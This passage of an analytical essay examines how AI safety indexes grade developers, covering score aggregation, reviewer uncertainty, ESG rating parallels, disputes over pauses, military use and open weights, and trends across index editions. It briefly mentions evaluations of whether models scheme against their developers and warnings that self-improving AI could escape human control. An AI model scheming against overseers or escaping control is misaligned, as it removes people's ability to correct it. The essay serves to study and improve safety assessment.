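| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0 |

(All columns except the published score are calculated from the rounded letters.)

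Those zeros result partly from rounding. An F covers every average below 0.7, so some reviewers may have given a D. If Meta's average for Existential Safety was 0.35, its geometric mean would be about 0.99 instead of 0. An index that uses a geometric mean has to work from unrounded scores, and its scale should not start at zero unless its designers intend a failure in one domain to cancel everything else.

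Under a third approach, a large lead in one domain counts no more than a small one, so its size can't offset losses elsewhere. In the basic form of this approach, the grader compares companies in pairs and counts the domains in which each is ahead. By this count, xAI beats Z.ai by two domains to one, with three ties, and Z.ai also loses to Alibaba Cloud. The OECD recommends non-compensatory methods like this one for indexes that combine very different goals, such as economic growth and environmental protection, where people may refuse to trade one for the other.

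Whether a high score for one safeguard should offset a low score for another depends on how the safeguards work. Outside testers and rewards for reporting flaws both help to find weaknesses in a model, so a company with unusually thorough outside testing can manage with a smaller reward programme. A whistleblowing policy, however good, does not stop a thief from copying the model's weights. This suggests using an arithmetic mean within each group of practices that can replace one another, and a stricter method to combine the group scores. One simple method is to cap the overall score at one point above the weakest domain's score. Using the published scores and letter grades, this cap would lower Anthropic to 2.3, still a C+, and Meta from a D+ to a D.

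### Why the grades have no error bars

The institute's reviewers didn't always agree, and their published comments give some idea of why. On Risk Assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while another credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether a model can do AI research or scheme against its developers. A reviewer who values breadth could grade the same evidence differently from one who values depth, which the institute allows. Reviewers may also differ in how strict they are, or in what they infer when a company doesn't disclose something.

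The usual measure of how such disagreement affects the average is the standard error, s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the reviewers' grades and n is the number of reviewers. With four reviewers, it is 0 if all four give a C and about 1.15 if two give an A and two give an F, although the average is 2.0 in both cases. Readers can't calculate s because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and they also don't know how many reviewers graded each domain.

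Suppose, for illustration, that four reviewers grade each of the six domains, their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 (about two steps, such as C to B-), and their errors are independent. The overall score would then have a standard error of 0.7 ÷ √24, or 0.14, and a 95% margin of roughly ±0.28. OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 2.00 to 2.56, which includes both C and C+, and the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be too small to show which did better.

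The errors are probably not independent, since a reviewer who is strict in one domain is likely to be strict in others. This makes the grades less certain than calculated. It affects the ranking less, because a strict reviewer lowers every company's grade.

Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but the institute could protect it and still publish the number of reviewers and the highest and lowest grade for each company and domain. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks that found a similar gap, with only 16% using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Publishing the range of grades would not show whether they are right, because all the reviewers worked from the same grading sheets, and a mistake in the sheets could skew all their grades in the same direction.

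### What happened with sustainability ratings

Investors have much longer experience with this kind of grade. Rating agencies have scored companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance since the 1980s, but they often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) investigated why by analysing six agencies' ratings, and the 709 indicators behind them, for the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014.

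The correlations between pairs of agencies' ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. A company in one agency's top 10% could be below average according to another. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Credit raters have a clearly defined task, estimating how likely a borrower is to default, while ESG raters have to decide what good performance means.

The researchers sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and calculated each agency's score for each company in each category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave to the categories. With this information they could divide the disagreement into three sources:

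| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies score the same category differently | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers a category that another leaves out | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies consider different categories important | 6% |

The shares depend somewhat on the method. Measurement accounted for 60% with an alternative set of categories, and scope mattered as much as measurement with a different statistical technique. Weights remained a minor factor in both cases.

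Some of the measurement disagreements are hard to excuse. The agencies' scores for whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board had a correlation of only 0.59, even though this is a matter of public record. For a few categories, including lobbying, some pairs of agencies had negatively correlated scores, so companies that one agency scored well tended to do badly with the other.

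Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others, even after the researchers allowed for the company's general quality and its performance in each category. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. The researchers suggest it may arise because agencies assign analysts to companies rather than to categories, so an analyst's general impression of a company influences its scores across categories. Missing data may also contribute, because some agencies don't allow a good score on an indicator if the company left the relevant question unanswered, whatever its practices are.

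### What carries over to AI scorecards

The study's percentages can't be applied to AI companies, because nobody has done the same analysis for them and too few companies are covered by several graders to allow it. But the study is a good reason to spend less effort arguing about weights and more checking the facts behind each indicator. Two graders who agreed on every weight could still disagree widely if one judged a policy adequate and the other judged it vague.

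The halo effect is a real possibility in the AI Safety Index. Each reviewer grades whole companies and may grade them in several domains, so a general opinion of xAI or Anthropic could influence all of those grades. The correlation of 0.95 between Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks is what a halo would produce, but it is also what one would see if careful companies were careful about everything. The institute could find out more by having some reviewers grade one indicator at a time for all companies, with the names removed where possible. (A reader who knows the field would recognise many of the documents anyway.)

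One way to resolve disagreement between scorecards is to average them. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, by Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, instead treats each ESG rating as a noisy measure and uses the other agencies' ratings to correct for the noise, which worked better in simulations than a simple average. Such corrections need raters whose errors are largely separate, and AI graders share too much of their evidence for that.

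Making every grader use the same method is not the answer either. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. That worry applies even more to AI, where tests go out of date quickly. Berg and colleagues propose a more modest step for ESG, in which every rater assigns its indicators to a shared list of categories. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute already share categories for safety frameworks, which is why their results can be compared at all.

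### Checks an index should publish

The OECD recommends two kinds of test. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the scores and ranks vary when the builder makes different reasonable choices. Sensitivity analysis shows which of those choices is responsible. Neither can rescue an index that starts from a poor definition of safety, but both are cheap, and the Joint Research Centre's *COIN Tool* implements many of the handbook's recommendations. For an AI safety index, a useful set of checks would be:

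1. Publish the unrounded score for every domain and state the rounding rule.
2. Mark each missing item, and show each company's grade with the gaps scored as zero and with the full range of possible values.
3. Report how many people graded each domain and how far apart their grades were.
4. Leave out each indicator and each domain in turn, and list the grades and ranks that change.
5. Draw several thousand random sets of weights and report how often each company comes out ahead of its neighbours.
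6. Repeat the calculation with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean and pairwise comparisons.
7. Have a second group of reviewers grade a sample of the evidence without seeing the first group's grades.
8. Say which choice makes the largest difference to each company's result.

The index can then give ranks as ranges. Across the published scores, the other arithmetic means in the table and the pairwise comparisons, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rank first to fourth in that order, and DeepSeek and Mistral stay eighth and ninth. Alibaba Cloud is fifth or sixth, and Z.ai and xAI could each be fifth to seventh.

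## Disagreements about what counts as success

Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and it stays first under almost any choice of weights. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Six days later, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put the number of signatories at more than 1,000. The signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chair and president, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers behind the index's grades.

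These people haven't necessarily contradicted themselves. Every safety grade depends on value judgements, and the index and the statement made different ones.

### Best in class or good enough

A company can be safer than all its competitors and still not be safe enough, and a C+ grade is consistent with both. When Anthropic came first in two earlier rankings, Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) called the result "damning with faint praise".

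The signatories also accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, which the company warns could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's stock market filing described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had made the same complaint about both Anthropic and OpenAI in July, and warned that people might lose control of AI for good. The signatories treat the issue as decisive, however good Anthropic's other practices are, but in the institute's index it counted mainly against one domain out of six, and Anthropic's better grades elsewhere made up for it.

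The statement's preamble describes Anthropic's competitors as running the same race, so the statement doesn't imply that they are safer. The preamble singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Part of the accusation is therefore about honesty, which the index barely measures.

The best evidence for the charge is that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. The evidence of self-serving lobbying is more mixed. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company proposed changes to California's SB 1047 and said the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, but never formally supported it. It did support SB 53. In September 2026, critics attacked a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override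 state laws only with a very strong federal standard, and he promised to revise the draft (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The number of signatures adds little evidence, because the signatories don't agree on what a safe company would do. Guillaume Verdon wants AI to advance faster. Nate Soares expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it first, so no company racing to build it could satisfy him. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Exame reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert, who has criticised Anthropic, found the text too strong.

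A relative standard is useful to a buyer or a job applicant, who has to choose among the companies that exist. It also gives each company a reason to overtake its competitors. But the leader can get worse and keep its place if the others get worse too. An absolute standard avoids this, but someone has to decide how much safety is enough, and that depends partly on how hard the problem is. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* views the company favorably on the assumption that its methods can solve the problem, and expects things to look grim for everyone if they can't.

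Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anyone who accepts that estimate and wants AI to be as safe as flying must conclude that no leading developer is safe enough, including the one that ranks first.

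### Disclosure or results

Information Sharing makes up a sixth of the institute's overall grade, and based on the letter grades, all nine companies would have a lower average without it. Anthropic gets its best grade in this category. It is the only one of the nine that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and a specification of how its models should behave.

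Anthropic argues that companies should have to publish their evaluations of catastrophic risk, because they shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe. This is the best case for grading companies on disclosure, because outsiders can't correct a bad test they never see. However, a company can publish a great deal about a dangerous model. According to Exame, the Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would restrict its plans.

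Ranking companies by test results alone would produce a very different order. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmarks, Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.98, OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai came first with 0.94, and Anthropic scored 0.86. Yet Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, received an F for Risk Assessment. Anthropic did have the best average on six other benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which cover traits such as honesty under pressure.

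None of these benchmarks shows whether a company could control a much more capable model. Documents are often the only evidence on that, so disclosure deserves some credit, but it should have a separate score. Otherwise a reader can't tell a company with safe models from one with informative reports.

### Present harm or possible catastrophe

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current systems can do. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions fraud schemes, malware and the theft of Mexican government data among the ways people have misused Claude. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from surveillance,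 hacking and military AI that already kills people. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Shoker says the change of subject is more comfortable for the companies.

The best argument for focusing on present harm is that it has identifiable victims and leaves evidence, so a grader can check whether a company reduced it. The argument for focusing on catastrophe is that extinction is irreversible, so a company has to prepare before there is any evidence of harm. Hubinger, for example, considers the risk from present models low but worries about future ones.

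On current harms alone, Anthropic clearly leads OpenAI, with a B- to a C. The two companies tie at D+ on existential safety, where Meta and the five companies ranked below it get an F. The index gives these two domains equal weight, but other domains also deal largely with catastrophic risk. Axios notes that several reviewers share the institute's concern about advanced AI. The institute admits that its Current Harms domain probably understates the harm, because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents and misses effects such as AI-associated psychosis or the erosion of users' independent thinking.

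### What 272 experts can and can't settle

One way to choose between these priorities is to ask experts how serious each risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the MIT study, which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their answers. The experts rated the severity of each risk on a five-point scale, assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards. The scale defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

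The four risks in this table and false information were the five with the highest expected severity. The last column shows the weight each of the four would get if weighted in proportion to its chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe within five years (95% interval) | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 28% |
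| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 27% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 23% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 22% |

The severity scores are nearly identical and the intervals overlap, so the study gives little reason to weight any of these four much more than the others, but it does support giving all four substantial weight in a safety grade. Participants assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which supports holding developers to account for risks that mostly fall on others.

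The study can't settle the dispute between present harm and catastrophe, because its scale already reflects a position on it. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm implies a value of $100,000 per death, far below what regulators in rich countries normally assume. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale also counts as catastrophic, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The study's five-year period also leaves out part of the decade that worries Hubinger.

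The ratings also don't translate directly into weights for companies' practices. The categories overlap, so an assessor who added up the first two rows would count some bioweapons twice. It would be better to weight each risk by how much developers could reduce it, because a large risk shouldn't count for much in a company's grade if the company can do little about it. The participants also rated every risk in a scenario with pragmatic safeguards, and anyone can use the public data to calculate the difference between the two scenarios, but that difference would still combine what developers and governments can do. Even with the safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities and centralised power.

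### Pausing alone or only with competitors

Competition is one of the risks in the table, and it is also the main reason companies give for weakening their promises to pause.

Anthropic's original promise to pause applied even if its competitors carried on. Under the policy it published in February 2026, it will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. Exame reports that Anthropic also promised public risk reports every three to six months and safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'.

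OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework envisaged pausing development or deployment if a model reached a danger threshold too early. Its 2025 version made the company's safeguards depend partly on what other developers adopt, on the grounds that safeguards do much less good if only some developers use them. The institute's reviewers concluded that DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments. Meta's 2025 framework promised to stop developing a model at its "critical" risk level. The reviewers think Meta has since backslid too, and criticise it for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving its board no power over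 deployment.

Critics answer that this reasoning is self-reinforcing. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, published in March 2026, argues that weaker commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments again. When Anthropic said in June that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing, the researcher Gary Marcus called the statement "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company didn't plan to take, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI*.

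The strength of Anthropic's reason depends on the length of the pause. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the leaders, and American competitors are closer, so a developer that stopped for a year would lose its lead. A delay of a few weeks to finish a test would sacrifice much less of that lead. The new commitment also has a gap, because it applies only to a company that thinks it is ahead. If every developer adopted it, at most one would have to consider stopping at any time, and two that were level could each cite the other as a reason to continue.

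A coordinated pause may never happen. The institute notes that recent calls for a pause by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind's chief executive depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause. Amodei has said that even an agreement among American companies could breach antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow improvements to their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

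If the criterion is a binding promise to stop even if competitors don't, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all fail, and Anthropic has retreated furthest because it had promised the most. If a conditional promise is enough, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind can claim some credit, but they should have to show what they have done to meet the condition, such as seeking an antitrust waiver or helping to develop ways to verify a pause. A company's conduct may also differ from its policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, a step its framework did not clearly require.

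### Limits on military use

The institute's reviewers wanted Anthropic to set stronger limits on military use, but the Pentagon had already penalised the company for its existing limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how Anthropic refused to authorise Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, the defence secretary ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

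Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, with different results. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes the judge calling the government's position an "Orwellian notion". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August the California court found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

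In Washington, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25, holding that the secretary had stayed within his authority. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Newsday reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. MeriTalk explained in April that, under the split rulings, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

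The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier's executives, and that an army at war can't depend on a supplier's permission. Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its model is unreliable, and that a mistake by an autonomous weapon can't be undone. Former senior national security officials filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so even people with defence experience disagree among themselves.

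xAI does better than Anthropic by the Pentagon's criterion and should do worse by the reviewers', because it has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans and Mistral was seeking defence work, so they applied their criterion unfairly. Their criticism of Anthropic still has some substance. When a journalist asked about a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, but said that the use broke none of Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. Those limits are a weak safeguard if Anthropic can't tell whether the military respects them.

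The dispute also shows why government expectations can't serve as a single standard. In June the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 because it considered the model a security risk. Four days after the September ruling, the White House published an accord in which Anthropic and five other companies committed to internal controls, outside assessments and board oversight. The president has also called claims about AI risk a "hoax", Center for AI Safety notes. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Safety graders would normally count that ability as a safeguard. An assessor therefore has to specify which agency's expectations a company met or failed to meet.

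### Openly released models

Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. It said its customers can adapt a model and build in the controls they need, and that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide for everyone what is safe. "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power," it said. Saeri and colleagues' results partly support this concern, since their experts ranked centralised power among the most severe risks. More than 50 companies also defended open-weight models as essential to American leadership in AI in a summer 2026 letter, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

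The argument against open release is that it can't be reversed. Anyone can train a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it after discovering a dangerous ability. This matters much more for a model with Mythos's hacking skills than for one that adds little to what criminals already have.

Releasing model weights doesn't explain Mistral's last place. Z.ai also releases its frontier weights, and it came fifth. One indicator directly penalizes open weights by grading whether users can remove a model's safeguards through further training, but another gives credit for letting customers run a model privately. If a reviewer gave all nine indicators in Current Harms equal weight, raising the first from an F to an A+ would add only 0.08 to Mistral's overall score of 0.33, leaving it behind DeepSeek. Mistral also had no published safety framework, didn't answer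 the questionnaire, and had the worst average on all four sets of safety benchmarks.

Mistral's objection to the benchmarks is stronger, because they test a model without the controls that a business customer might add. But customers don't have to add them. A fair assessment would report separate results for the model as released, with the developer's recommended controls, and after an attempt to remove its safeguards. A criminal could use the model as released or try to remove its safeguards, while a careful business would use the recommended controls.

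### Obeying national rules or going beyond them

The institute's reviewers called the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance about highly advanced AI "complete passivity". They gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for practices that Chinese law encourages, but wanted both companies to do their own safety research and publish frameworks.

The Chinese companies' best defence is that they are bound by laws, which are harder to abandon than promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could all rewrite their pause pledges because they had written them. Chinese authorities can fine companies up to 5% of turnover, suspend a service or revoke a licence. They also use formally voluntary technical standards to judge whether companies comply with binding rules.

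This defence works only where there is a rule. China requires companies to label AI-generated text, and the institute counts DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as doing so, while it found no labelling system in use at Anthropic or OpenAI. If the aim is labelled text, it shouldn't matter whether a company acted out of conviction or because the law required it. But the reviewers' criticism is justified for frontier risks, because China's binding rules don't explicitly cover them and a company can obey every rule without preparing for them.

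### Letting readers re-score

An assessor can't resolve these disagreements but can show clearly what follows from each position. The first step is to publish facts before grades. This table uses the institute's findings, but the labels for the three Chinese companies are inferred from the legal requirement.

| Company | Published safety framework | Frontier weights released | Labels AI-written text |
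|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | None found |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | None found |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | Required by law |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Required by law |
| xAI | Yes | No | None found |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Required by law |
| Mistral | No | Yes | None found |

Suppose each column is worth one point and a legal requirement counts as a yes. A reader who thinks companies should keep frontier weights private would give Google DeepMind three points and Z.ai one. A reader who agrees with Mistral would give each company two. The two readers agree on every fact in the table, and they can see that their scores differ only because they disagree about open release.

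For a full scorecard, an assessor should:

1. Write each criterion as a test that a company can pass or fail, and give the most plausible opposite criterion next to it. "Has promised to pause even if competitors don't" belongs beside "has promised to pause if competitors do".
2. Name the people or agencies that hold each view, and say which one the published grade follows.
3. Apply every criterion to every company, including those that never claimed to meet it.
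4. Say which failures no other strength can offset, such as racing to build self-improving AI for the signatories of the November statement.
5. Give the pass mark separately from the ranking, so that a company can be first and still fail.
6. Release the facts, criteria and weights as a spreadsheet that readers can change.

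## Comparing scores over time

OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026. In those seven months, the Future of Life Institute added indicators, changed its panel of reviewers and collected new evidence, and OpenAI released more capable models. Any of these changes could have lowered the grade even if the company had not become less careful.

### What has to stay fixed

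Scores from different years show a change in a company's conduct only if everything else that affects them has stayed the same. The indicators, pass marks and rules about evidence must be the same, and the reviewers must be equally strict. An industry average must also cover the same companies.

Laws and public expectations can change what reviewers count as good. Before 2026, a large developer that published a safety framework did so by choice. California's SB 53 has required it since January 2026, so a reviewer might reasonably stop giving credit for it. A company that did the same thing in 2025 and 2026 would then lose marks.

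Graders sometimes have to change their criteria because AI changes. They can still preserve the trend if they score the old evidence a second time, under the new criteria. Call the old score O, the new score N, and the old evidence's score under the new criteria M. Then

N − O = (N − M) + (M − O)

The first bracket is the change in the company, and the second is the effect of the new criteria. If a score falls from 50 to 40 and M is 42, two points of the drop are due to the company and eight are due to the new criteria.

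Graders cannot hold the models' capabilities fixed, so the same safeguards can allow more harm from one year to the next. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a cyberattack, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. The other 100 get help, and one of them carries out a serious attack. If the next model is capable enough that 20 of the 100 succeed, the same safeguards allow 20 serious attacks a year. To get back to one, the developer would have to stop 99.95% of the attempts.

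Stelling and colleagues therefore want developers to set thresholds in pairs. When a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards have to reach a matching level of effectiveness. They add that a developer may have to improve its safeguards even if the model stays the same, because attackers find new methods.

A more dangerous model adds duties to R, the list of what society can reasonably expect. If the developer keeps doing what it did before, P stays the same and the expectation gap, R − P, grows. A yes-or-no indicator such as "has safeguards against cyber misuse" won't show this growth, so a grader should also report how much protection the current model needs.

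### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

Seven experts graded six companies for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The first column below shows their letter grades, as reported by the United Nations University. The later scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

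| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |

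All five companies improved between the first two editions, but the institute had also revised its indicators, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

The institute then dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks and added four indicators, three of them for signing codes or statements, which raised the total from 33 to 35. It also moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing. OpenAI's governance grade rose from C- to C+ in that edition, while the institute was criticising the company for lobbying against state laws. Moving the indicator may have helped OpenAI, although reviewers also preferred its new legal structure to that of a purely for-profit company.

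The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, both in Current Harms. Two reviewers left and one joined.

The evidence changed more. Meta ignored the questionnaire in December but answered it in July, while xAI answered it in December but not in July. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the questionnaire probably explains only a small part of Meta's rise, because the company had also published a fuller safety framework.

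Scores can also be out of date by the time they are published. Reviewers had finished the July 2025 scores before xAI released Grok 4 that month without a system card, so the scores don't reflect that release.

The average published score fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026. Without Mistral, which was newly included, the July average would have been 1.39. Adding Mistral therefore accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.28 fall.

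### Did OpenAI get worse?

The Future of Life Institute also published the December grades for each domain, so it is possible to see where OpenAI lost ground.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | B | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |

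The overall score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary between the two letter grades. If four reviewers graded each domain, a one-step drop in two or three of those 24 grades would have caused the whole fall. The fall is far too small to show that OpenAI became less careful.

OpenAI's risk assessment grade fell from B to C+, which the new indicators can't explain because they belong to another domain. Anthropic's grade fell by the same amount, and OpenAI now led the domain. The reviewers may have become stricter, or they may have expected more from companies with more dangerous models. They may also have responded to real failings, such as OpenAI's practice of letting staff use a model widely before outsiders had finished testing it. To find out, the institute could ask the current panel to grade the December evidence again, and a grade other than B would show that the standard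 had changed.

A steady score needs the same scrutiny, because the results behind it may have changed. Anthropic's overall score changed by only 0.01 between these two editions, but its grades rose in four of the six domains and fell in the other two. It also received a C+ for risk assessment in both July 2025 and July 2026. In 2025 it was the only company that had run biological-risk trials with human participants. In 2026 it had run none on its flagship model, but its strong tests for other dangers may have made up for that.

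The institute concluded in July 2025 that capabilities were advancing faster than risk management. Five months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had higher scores. Both findings could be right, because a company can improve its practices and still fall further behind the risk management its models require.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores disclosure rather than safety, is the clearest example of the problem of changing criteria. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes plans to track whether developers become more or less transparent over time and to adjust the indicators as AI changes, but these aims later conflicted.

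The first edition had 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-two covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its risks, and 35 covered how people use it. The researchers searched public documents from ten companies and found an average score of 37.

The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), kept the 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point, but it asked companies to report on themselves, and 14 agreed. The average score rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. Without those disclosures, the average score would have been about 44.

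Of the three companies that submitted the same model as in 2023, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Since AI21 Labs' model had not changed, its whole gain must have come from changes in what the company disclosed and how the researchers collected it.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, then rewrote most of the test.

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators | Average score |
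|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | The same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

Some of the adapted indicators are harder to satisfy. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few rules became more lenient. For example, a company can now earn a point for naming a supplier that holds the missing information. The scorers are unlikely to have caused the fall in scores, because two researchers scored every item independently in each edition and agreed on 85% in the first two editions and 89% in the third.

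The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and all scored poorly or moderately. The published figures imply that the other nine companies averaged between 45 and 50, so the newcomers lowered the overall average by roughly five to nine points.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed, but the average scores alone can't establish that. Disclosure fell by about five points if the 2024 evidence would have earned 46 under the new criteria, but improved by about five if it would have earned 36. Nobody appears to have rescored the 2024 evidence this way, and it would be hard to do fairly because companies had no reason in 2024 to answer 55 questions they had not yet been asked.

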